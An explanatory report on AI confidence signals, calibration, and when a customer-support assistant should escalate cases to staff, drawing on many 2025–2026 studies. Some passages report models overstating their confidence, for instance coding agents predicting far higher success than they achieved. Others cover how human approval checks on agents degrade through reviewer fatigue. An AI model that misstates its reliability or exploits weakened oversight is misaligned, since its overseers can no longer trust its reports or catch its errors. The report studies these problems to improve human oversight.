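GPT-5's ordinary wording did not help predict whether its answers were right, and telling it to hedge barely helped, but its numerical confidence ratings were fairly informative. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings were useless for choosing which answers to check, while its hedges were among the best signals in the study. A company has to test both forms on its own assistant, since results for one model are weak evidence about another.

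Claude Sonnet 4 is also a clear example of a model that doesn't always express its uncertainty. Its hedges separated many of its right answers from its wrong ones, so it evidently had some information about which were which, but its numerical confidence ratings didn't reflect this. Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.50 when it expressed confidence in ordinary wording and 0.56 when it used numbers. The AUROC was 0.73 when Tao and colleagues sampled several answers and measured how much the answers differed.

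The AUROC scoring slightly favours uncertainty expressed in words, because it counts a reply such as "I don't know" as a confidence of 0. A model therefore gets credit for declining questions as well as for choosing its hedges well. The ECE figures leave such replies out.

Training can make a model's ordinary wording a better guide to whether its answer is right. Tao and colleagues took 200 SimpleQA questions, measured how much Qwen3 8B's sampled answers to each one disagreed, and fine-tuned the model on sentences that expressed a matching level of doubt. With no instruction to hedge, the model's AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on other SimpleQA questions and from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. The larger gain on NQ-Open suggests that the training worked better where the model already knew more, but two sets aren't enough to be sure.

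### Does "I think" always mean the same thing?

A model's hedges might be useful even if people would take them to mean a different level of confidence. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% sure, software could learn to treat "perhaps" as 80%. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models are this consistent across 13 models and 11 datasets.

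They measured the confidence behind a sentence by having the model answer the same question again several times. A judge then counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If the assistant writes "I think the guarantee covers the pump" and 3 of 10 further answers contradict it, the confidence behind that sentence is 70%. The value of a phrase is the average over all the sentences that contain it:

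$$\text{value of a phrase} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left(1-\frac{c_i}{K}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the number of sentences with the phrase, $K$ is the number of further answers, and $c_i$ is the number of those answers that contradict sentence $i$.

Liu and Cohan tested whether a phrase keeps its value by estimating that value on one part of a dataset and using it to predict the confidence behind new sentences, either from the same dataset or from a different one. They also measured how much a single phrase's value varies between datasets and how much the values of different phrases vary within a dataset, in both cases as a standard deviation divided by the average.

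| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Spread of one phrase between datasets | Spread of different phrases within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A phrase like "probably" indicates a fairly consistent level of confidence within one kind of task, but a much less consistent one across tasks. For GPT-5, the confidence value learned for a phrase on one dataset was off by 26 points on average when applied to another. In 12 of the 13 models, confidence varied more for the same phrase across datasets than it did between different phrases within one dataset. The subject may therefore be a better guide to the model's confidence than whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

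The models usually kept their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the average rank correlation (1 means an identical order) fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains, so a support desk could sensibly treat hedging as a yes-or-no signal instead of giving each phrase its own percentage.

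A stronger prompt, which told four of the models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, made the values of their phrases even more similar. Larger models used phrases more consistently across subjects than smaller ones, but distinguished less between the phrases.

Liu and Cohan compare a model's phrasing with the consistency of its answers, not their accuracy, so their results concern uncertainty that the phrasing doesn't clearly convey. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, their method treats it as fully confident and counts an unhedged statement of that answer as faithful.

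### Right answers and answerable questions

Besides judging whether its answer is right, an assistant should notice when a question has no proper answer, for example because the customer didn't name the machine or assumed something false. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether the same confidence signal works for both.

The experiment used five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and a sample of SelfAware questions, half of them unanswerable. Each question went into one of three groups: answerable and answered correctly, answerable but answered wrongly, or unanswerable. Confidence means the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, not a number it wrote.

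In Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardised scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. Confidence therefore separated right answers from the other two groups but did not separate those groups from each other. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations to recognise unanswerable questions scored right answers at 0.90, wrong answers at 0.86 and unanswerable questions at −0.90. It separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones but did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

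Wagner also tested 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five models.

| Signal | Right or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false assumption (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer's words | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model if it can answer correctly | – | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
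| Classifier on internal activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words in the question alone | – | 0.87 | 0.59 |

SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical, so a program that only counts the words in a question reaches 0.87, which makes the 0.97–0.99 in the third column less impressive. The Reddit questions are a fairer test because they all come from the same forum. On those, the internal classifier reached about 0.7, a simpler method of reading the same activations reached 0.74–0.78, and confidence was close to chance.

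Both causes of confident errors appear in these results. The models had some internal evidence of false assumptions that their confidence didn't reflect, but at an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8, there were many false assumptions that neither method of reading the activations could detect. Model size seems to matter for ordinary wrong answers. The internal classifier predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59–0.64 in the two smallest models, compared with 0.80–0.88 in the three larger ones, so the smallest models may have had little evidence to express.

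Telling a model to point out false assumptions doesn't give it the ability to recognize them. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false assumption in 120 Reddit questions. When Wagner told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of sound questions. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false ones and 78% of the sound ones, which is no better than chance.

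Results improved when the internal classifier decided which questions got the special instruction. Llama then challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. At the support desk, the ordinary instruction would lead the assistant to correct more than half of the customers who had made no mistake. Some corrections were also wrong. When Llama always had the instruction, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of the false assumptions, though it may have missed some correct challenges that were worded differently.

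A single confidence number can't show both whether the assistant knows the answer and whether the question is sound. Ordinary confidence hardly changes when a question is incomplete or rests on a false assumption, and even if it did, a low number would be ambiguous. Suppose the assistant writes "20%" after answering "Which descaler should I use?" It may not know the right descaler for a machine it has identified, in which case staff should answer. Or the customer may not have named the machine, in which case the assistant should ask. A second field recording whether the question is complete and rests on true assumptions would let software tell these cases apart.

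Wagner tested two thresholds of this kind, one for confidence and one for answerability. The aim was to answer as many questions correctly as possible while letting the model answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions it would get wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, a confidence threshold alone kept 31% of the right answers, while the two thresholds kept 75%. A single score that combined both signals kept 81%, so merging them can work if the only decision is whether to answer, but the combined score doesn't show whether the problem is low confidence or an unanswerable question. These percentages are based on 16 right answers, so the exact figures mean little.

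Another limit is that Wagner used small models and didn't test written percentages, so these results may not apply to assistants that write a number. In ConfidenceBench, larger models did write "25%" for most unknowable questions, so when the problem is obvious, a stated number can reflect whether the question is answerable. False assumptions in customers' questions are usually harder to notice than the problem with a question about the colour of a kiosk.

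### From one subject to another

A confidence signal can score well across a whole support desk even if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within any subject. Suppose half of the 10,000 questions are about recipes and half about guarantees. The assistant writes "90%" on every recipe question and gets 95% right. It writes "70%" on every guarantee question and gets 65% right. The AUROC is 0.73 over all the questions but 0.50 within either subject, because every answer in a subject has the same confidence. The signal only separates recipe questions from the harder guarantee questions, which the company could do by topic alone.

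Real models partly behave like this. In Liu and Cohan's tests, the confidence behind a given phrase tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations of 0.6 or more for 8 of the 13 models. This helps sort a mixed stream of questions, but is less useful to a team that handles only questions about guarantees.

Performance also varies between similar datasets. Tao and colleagues' three main datasets all contain short factual questions, but GPT-5 mini's stated numbers had an AUROC of 0.81 on SimpleQA, 0.74 on NQ-Open and 0.79 on PopQA. The figures for its ordinary wording were 0.76, 0.54 and 0.57. A company that tested only on SimpleQA would have concluded that the model's ordinary wording was a decent signal, but it was barely better than chance on the real search queries in NQ-Open.

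A model can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical scenes and words from books but slightly underconfident on unknowable questions. Subtracting a fixed amount from its confidence would reduce the error on the first two kinds but increase it on the third. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question in the benchmark, which is easier to correct.

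The difference seems even larger between answering questions and doing work. A small 2026 study looked at 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on general knowledge, common misconceptions, school maths and software repairs. Confidence was a useful guide to errors on the structured question-answering tasks but of little use on the software repairs. The study covers only two models, both fairly old, and its author trusts the contrast between the tasks more than the exact figures. Evidence from newer coding agents is consistent with this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on tasks where the true rate was 35%.

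One possible reason is that a factual answer depends on a single fact, whereas a repair depends on many steps and on code the model may not have read. The model has no internal sign of a problem in a file it didn't read. If that is the main cause, training methods such as RLCR, which reward stated confidence that matches accuracy, would help less with software than running more tests would. Neither study distinguishes this explanation from the possibility that the model registers doubt but doesn't state it.

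### Fine-tuning that removes admissions

A company may test how well its assistant admits ignorance, then later fine-tune it on new product facts. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAT* that such fine-tuning can destroy the behaviour almost completely. They took two models that normally admitted ignorance, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trained each separately on three datasets: two of invented facts and one of news from the first half of 2025. They then asked questions that the models couldn't possibly answer, and people judged whether each reply acknowledged this.

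| Training method | Llama 3 8B admits ignorance | Qwen2.5 7B admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all parameters | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added parameters) | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| Mixing other examples into the training | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

All the methods taught the new facts almost perfectly, so a company that tested only those facts would notice nothing wrong. In one example, the researchers asked Llama whose death Cardinal Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The correct answer was Pope Francis. Before fine-tuning, Llama replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

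The result is similar to the one in *Know the Unknown*, where training on questions that all had answers made a model stop reporting missing information. The result also shows that LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses less compute, isn't safe just because it leaves the original parameters unchanged.

To look for an explanation, Shen and colleagues examined Llama's activations. Before fine-tuning, the activations for familiar facts and for invented ones formed clearly separate groups. After ordinary fine-tuning on one set of invented facts, the activations for a second invented set, which the model had never seen, overlapped with those for familiar facts. This suggests that the training blurred the model's internal distinction between familiar and invented facts, and didn't only suppress the words "I don't know". However, the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to a few, so it may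 hide some remaining difference. A classifier trained on the new activations would be a better test of whether the two groups can still be told apart.

Their remedy, SEAT, changes the training in two ways:

1. It freezes most of the model's parameters, chosen at random, and trains only the rest. Freezing 80% worked best. This limits how far the model's activations can move on questions unrelated to the new facts.
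2. It makes a copy of each training example with an invented name in place of the real subject, and penalises the new model if it treats the copy differently from the original model.

If the company teaches the assistant that a certain coffee machine has a three-year guarantee, the copy might mention a "Velmora 9" that doesn't exist. The original assistant would admit that it doesn't know this machine, and the penalty trains the new one to keep doing so. The full loss is

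$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + \gamma\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{facts}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new facts. The KL term measures how far the new model's predictions on the altered copies have moved from the original model's, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On Llama trained with one of the invented sets, freezing parameters alone preserved admissions on 81% of the questions, the penalty alone preserved them on 63%, and the two together preserved them on 95%. Choosing which parameters to freeze more carefully raised the 81% to 91%, but made no difference when the penalty was also used. The trained models still recalled 99% of ordinary facts, so they hadn't begun to decline everything.

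SEAT needs only the company's own training examples and a copy of the original model, which makes it easier to use than methods that require the developer's private training data. But it requires access to the model's parameters, and Shen and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also measured only admissions in words, not stated percentages. A model might still write "I'm not aware of that" when asked about invented products while its percentages become less accurate for real ones, so a company would need to measure calibration and discrimination again after each round of fine-tuning.

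## When should an admission send the case to a person?

The right threshold for handing a case to a person depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much staff time costs. If both are given a price, the threshold can be calculated with a formula.

### The cost rule

Let $h$ be the cost of a handoff and $w$ the cost of an error that nobody corrects. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, sending it costs $(1-p)w$ on average. Handing the case over costs $h$, assuming for now that the person always gets it right. The company should therefore escalate when $(1-p)w > h$, which is the same as

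$$p < 1 - \frac{h}{w}$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a handoff costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $20. Then $w = 4h$ and the threshold is 75%. Sending the answer about the second-hand coffee machine, with 55% confidence, would cost $9 on average, so the assistant should hand the case to staff. Sending an answer with 90% confidence would cost $2 on average, so the assistant should send it.

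One assistant may need several thresholds. If a mistake in a recipe costs $6, the threshold is about 17%, and if a mistake about a safety valve costs $500, it is 99%.

A constant bias in the stated confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the assistant always overstates its confidence by 10 points, the software escalates only when $p$ is below 65%, instead of 75%. Answers with $p$ between 65% and 75% now go out, and each costs up to $2 more than a handoff. If 1,000 answers a month are spread evenly over that range, the loss is about $1,000 a month. With a 20-point bias and the same number of answers per point, the loss is about $4,000 a month, because twice as many answers go out that should have been escalated, and the average loss on each one doubles.

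The company can correct for a constant bias by setting its software's confidence threshold to 85% instead of 75%. That won't work for a model that is overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was in ConfidenceBench.

Developers can also build the cost rule into the model through $L$, the penalty for a wrong answer in the three-way reward. Compared with a handoff, a right answer saves the company $h$ and a wrong one costs it an extra $w - h$. Dividing both by $h$ gives the reward's 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of

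$$L = \frac{w}{h} - 1$$

With this penalty, the reward's threshold $L/(1+L)$ equals $1 - h/w$.

| Cost of an error, in handoffs | Threshold | Matching training penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 75% | 3 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 99% | 99 |

If the cost of a handoff later rises from $5 to $10, the confidence threshold below which a case goes to a person should fall from 75% to 50%, and a model trained with the old penalty needs retraining.

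### When the person can be wrong too

Staff make mistakes as well. If the person has probability $q$ of being right, a handoff costs $h + (1-q)w$, and escalating pays only when

$$q - p > \frac{h}{w}$$

With $w = 4h$, the person has to be more than 25 points likelier than the assistant to get the case right. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Question | Assistant right | Staff right | Difference | Escalate? |
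|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which month will my pump fail? | 5% | 5% | 0 | No |
| Which descaler suits a machine discontinued in 1998? | 30% | 45% | 15 | No |
| Does the guarantee cover a second owner? | 55% | 95% | 40 | Yes |
| How much water does the tank hold? | 97% | 98% | 1 | No |

The assistant is least sure about the pump, but no colleague knows the answer either, so it should tell the customer it is unsure without handing the case to a person.

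Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced this approach in *Predict Responsibly* and called it learning to defer. They showed that an ordinary reject rule, which applies the same penalty to every rejected case, is a special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is constant. One of their examples is a model that often misses a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor misses it even more often, the model should give its answer even when it is uncertain.

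The best-measured example is *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), which studied photographs of the retina that doctors use to find damage from diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%, but on about 5% of the images the doctors were less likely to be wrong. The best division of the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, lower than with full automation.

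Part of that gain came from moving doctors' time to the hard images. The algorithm made no errors on a large group of images, which freed enough time for several doctors to look at each hard one. Raghu and colleagues also found that choosing which images doctors should see by the algorithm's uncertainty beat both full automation and doctors alone, and that choosing by the predicted difference between human and algorithmic error did even better. A company that knows only its assistant's confidence can therefore get some of the benefit, but to get the rest it needs records of how often its staff are right on each kind of question.

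Those records can go out of date within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether an expert's recent decisions were right and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. On three tasks, it beat a system that ignored time, though the experts in those tests were simulated.

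A handoff can also add to the assistant's work instead of replacing it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes an artificial task in which the model is given one feature and the expert another, and neither can find the answer alone. Combining their information then works better than choosing between them. The guarantee question is similar, since the assistant has read the terms and the colleague knows how the company treats second owners.

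### A threshold with an error guarantee

The cost rule needs calibrated confidence. A company may also want a promise that no more than, say, 20% of the answers its assistant sends will be wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence can support such a promise. It covers eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models made 25,168 predictions in all on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

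Shen first had to fix TruthfulQA, because the version used always listed the correct option first. A program that always chose "A" would have answered every question correctly. Shuffling the options reduced that program's score to about 25%.

Each model gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. For each model-test pair, Shen set aside 200 questions with known answers and used them for two purposes.

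The first job was recalibration. Platt scaling fits a smooth rising curve that turns the stated number into an estimate of the real chance of being right:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b\big)$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence, $\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ and $\sigma$ is its inverse. The 200 questions determine $a$ and $b$. The change reduced Gemma 3 1B's calibration error on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030.

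Temperature scaling, a common alternative, leaves out $b$, so it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. Some of the small models stated high confidence but got fewer than half of the questions right, so temperature scaling can't calibrate them. Eight of the 22 pairs ended up within about one point of the minimum error that Shen calculated for this situation.

Recalibration can't improve the choice of cases, though. If 90% becomes 70% and 80% becomes 45%, the first answer still ranks above the second. A threshold of 60% on the new scale keeps exactly the answers that a threshold of 85% kept on the old one, so the available combinations of coverage and risk stay the same.

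The second job was choosing the threshold. Suppose that, at some threshold, the model answers 100 of the 200 questions and gets 10 wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which 10 or fewer errors in 100 answers would occur only 5% of the time. In this example the bound is 16.4%. This is below 20%, so the threshold would meet a 20% limit.

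That calculation assumes the company chose the threshold before seeing the results. If it tries 20 thresholds and picks the best, it has 20 chances to be fooled by luck. Shen therefore divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. This raises the bound in the example to about 21%, so 10 errors in 100 answers no longer meet the 20% limit.

Only three of the 22 pairs qualified at 20%:

| Model and test | Right before any deferral | Coverage | Error rate on new questions |
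|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 87.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

None qualified at the 10% error limit. With 20 thresholds to choose from, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most 24 errors under the 20% limit and 8 under the 10% limit. The most accurate model would make about 16. A higher threshold could in principle remove the extra errors, but confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. The models below 2 billion parameters had AUROCs near 0.5, and the best pairs only reached 0.63 to 0.66. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying its wrong answers.

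In the first row of the table, the threshold had little effect because the model was accurate enough to answer nearly every question. Deferral made a large difference only in the third row, where reducing the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2% required handing over 56% of the questions. Luck in the 200 questions may also have affected the results, since Gemma 3 12B failed on ARC despite being more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, which passed.

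Thresholds didn't transfer between tests. When Shen applied five models' ARC thresholds to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Adjusting the confidence separately for each test brought Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over. A support desk that chose its threshold on recipe questions would have to use guarantee questions to choose another for guarantees.

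The guarantee also fails if later questions differ from the sample. These models are small and fairly old, and the tests were multiple choice, so larger assistants may well qualify more often, though the arithmetic for 200 questions is the same for them.

### A cost test in content moderation

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) compares the cost of human review with the cost of an error in content moderation. A language model decides whether a post breaks a policy, and the system either accepts the decision or sends it to a human moderator. The researchers, most of whom work at the content-moderation company Zefr, estimated the cost of a review from the moderator's time and wages, and the cost of an error from the customers the business would lose. By their estimate, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error.

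The decision to escalate came from a small statistical model that predicts whether the language model is right. It combines the probabilities of the answer, the stated confidence, and two special answers the language model can give: that the evidence is inconclusive, or that the policy doesn't cover the case. These two answers also help route cases, because an unclear video can go to a senior moderator and an unclear policy to the people who write it.

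On a public set of moderated texts, the combined score was better at detecting errors than any single signal. Its AUROC was 0.93 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.84 for the answer probabilities. The published costs also fell sharply. Trusting every decision cost the same $127 for each model because every test set contained 135 errors.

| Model | Best single signal | Combined score | Share escalated (combined) | Combined score, recalculated |
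|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $132 | $38 | 16% | $127 |
| GPT-4o | $74 | $51 | 17% | $134 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $69 | $45 | 24% | $150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $122 | $77 | 25% | $170 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $74 | $41 | 18% | $133 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $97 | $69 | 26% | $170 |
| Qwen3 14B | $98 | $56 | 23% | $153 |

The last column is needed because the published formula seems to count the benefit of each caught error twice. The formula adds $w$ for every error that goes out and subtracts $w$ for every error a moderator catches, but the first term already excludes caught errors. The recalculated column adds $w$ for each missed error and $h$ for each review. Its figures are approximate because they are worked back from the published costs and the number of reviews.

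On that basis, none of the seven models saves money compared with trusting every decision. This is because, when a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated decisions are wrong. For GPT-4o mini, about 95 of 148 were wrong, which is almost exactly break-even. The double counting makes the best threshold look like 68% instead of 36%, so the system escalated too much.

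The combined score still clearly improves on the single signals and is cheaper for six of the seven models. For GPT-4o mini, the best single signal would cost about $229 when recalculated. If an error cost four times as much as a review, the same 148 escalations for GPT-4o mini would cut the total cost by about 43%.

Results were weaker on a set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Even by the published formula, the combined score did no better than the best single signals for Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.2 11B. For Qwen3 32B, escalating cost $47, while trusting every answer cost $42. Removing stated confidence from the combined score raised costs by roughly 5–15%, so it added information that the model's answer probabilities didn't contain.

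### Cases where confidence shouldn't decide

Some questions need a manager's authority however sure the assistant is, and a confidence threshold will miss them. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) handles these with fixed rules that the language model can't override. Its assistant helps salespeople with price quotes, and ordinary code sends a quote to a manager if the discount exceeds the salesperson's limit or the profit margin is too low. For everything else, the software uses confidence thresholds that kept errors to 10% on earlier data, and passes uncertain decisions to the salesperson.

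In a simulation of 1,512 decisions, the fixed rules sent 42.5% to a manager. The assistant settled 38.0% automatically, and the salesperson decided the other 19.5%. About 89% of the automatic decisions on whether to commit to a quote were right, close to the target.

The thresholds were less reliable at finding the 49 risky quotes that no rule covered. The assistant sent 11 of these to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15. It also sent 90 quotes to the manager needlessly. If a company can write down a condition for a handoff, a rule in code is probably safer than relying on the model to express doubt.

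### Limited reviewer time

The cost rule charges the same amount for every handoff, but when staff are busy, each new case also delays the others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the calculation. The threshold becomes

$$1 - \frac{M}{w}$$

where $M$ is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the extra waiting. If a handoff costs $5 and makes other customers wait at a cost of $3, the threshold for a $20 error falls from 75% to 60%. In the simulations of Saketos and colleagues, a review cost a quarter of an error. Their formulas imply that the threshold never rose above about 69%, even with an empty queue. It fell as the queue grew, and when the queue was full, the system had to answer everything itself.

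A support desk that can handle only 1,500 of its 2,000 escalations could rank them by expected saving, $(q-p)w$, and take the top 1,500. Sorting by confidence alone would fill some of those places with questions about when a pump will fail.

Saketos and colleagues also describe a problem with learning the threshold from live cases. Staff check only the answers that the software escalates. If a few early results make answers at 80% confidence look reliable when they aren't, the software stops escalating them, and no later reviews can correct the mistake. Their method assumes that each confidence level is unreliable until enough reviews show otherwise. On medical exam questions, where agreement between 20 sampled answers was a poor guide to accuracy, a system that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best learning method.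 A simpler precaution for a support desk is to have staff check a random sample of the answers sent without review.

### Reviewers who stop looking

More escalation can also make reviewers worse at catching problems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request per session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

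Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less, but that doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of requests, which is weaker evidence because most commands are safe.

Open-source projects show a slower change. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the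 extra approvals. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

Hospitals have already had this problem with software that warns about drugs. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert in a visit, and by 10% when repeated alerts rose by 5%. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separate two possible causes. Clinicians may have too much to process, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. More staff would help with the first, while the second calls for fewer repeated alerts.

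*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows, in a model of a reviewer who tires, that escalating more cases beyond some point makes the system less safe. Suppose the support desk's staff receive 2,000 cases, of which 1,600 have wrong answers, and they correct 95% of those errors, or 1,520. If the company raises the threshold and sends them 5,000 cases with 1,800 wrong answers, and they now correct only 80% of the errors, they fix 1,440.

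Most of this evidence concerns people who click "approve" or "reject". A colleague who has to write the answer about second owners has to think about it, so the decline may be smaller. It could return if the company shows staff the assistant's draft with a "send" button beside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity name approval fatigue as a central weakness of human oversight, and that Microsoft recommends escalating only actions with a high impact or real uncertainty.

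### From 1,000 errors to 540 handoffs

Suppose the assistant is about to give 1,000 wrong answers. If it admits uncertainty in 60% of these cases, 600 replies contain an admission. If the detector finds 90% of those and the company escalates every one it finds, 540 reach a person:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 540$$

The other 460 go out to customers. In 400 of them the assistant expressed no doubt, and in 60 the detector missed it.

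A perfect detector would raise the number of detected cases from 540 to 600. Raising the admission rate from 60% to 80%, with the detector unchanged, would raise it to 720. If the handoff rule escalated only three quarters of the 540 detected cases, staff would receive 405. If they got 90% of those right, about 365 of the original 1,000 errors would end in a correct answer.

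## Do models hand over at the right moments?

The cost rule gives the confidence below which a case should go to a person, but an assistant that decides for itself when to hand over may use a different threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight models from four families, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher.

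Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case with a hint about how predictable such cases are (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700), then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate the case to a person.

### Each model has its own threshold

All eight models escalated less when the hint gave a higher accuracy, but some were far more cautious than others. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and call the accuracy at which it crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold. Under the cost rule, a threshold of $p^*$ is right when an error is $1/(1-p^*)$ times as bad as a handoff. The last column gives this ratio for each model.

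| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line is still above 50% at perfect accuracy. No cost ratio justifies that, because a handoff has no benefit when the answer is certain to be right. The other thresholds aren't wrong in themselves, since nobody had told the models what an error would cost. But a company that replaced GPT-5 nano with GPT-5 mini would get an assistant that hands over much less readily, while one that moved from the small Qwen model to the large one would get an assistant that hands over more readily.

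DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hint. If a model escalates 30% of loan cases without a hint, and also 30% with a hint of 85%, they take 85% as its estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Some errors cancelled out in the averages. GPT-5 mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loans and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

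This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than a stated percentage would be. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, but a model might also escalate more because it has less information.

### Following a rule without self-knowledge

The researchers next told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model's choice followed the 75% rule.

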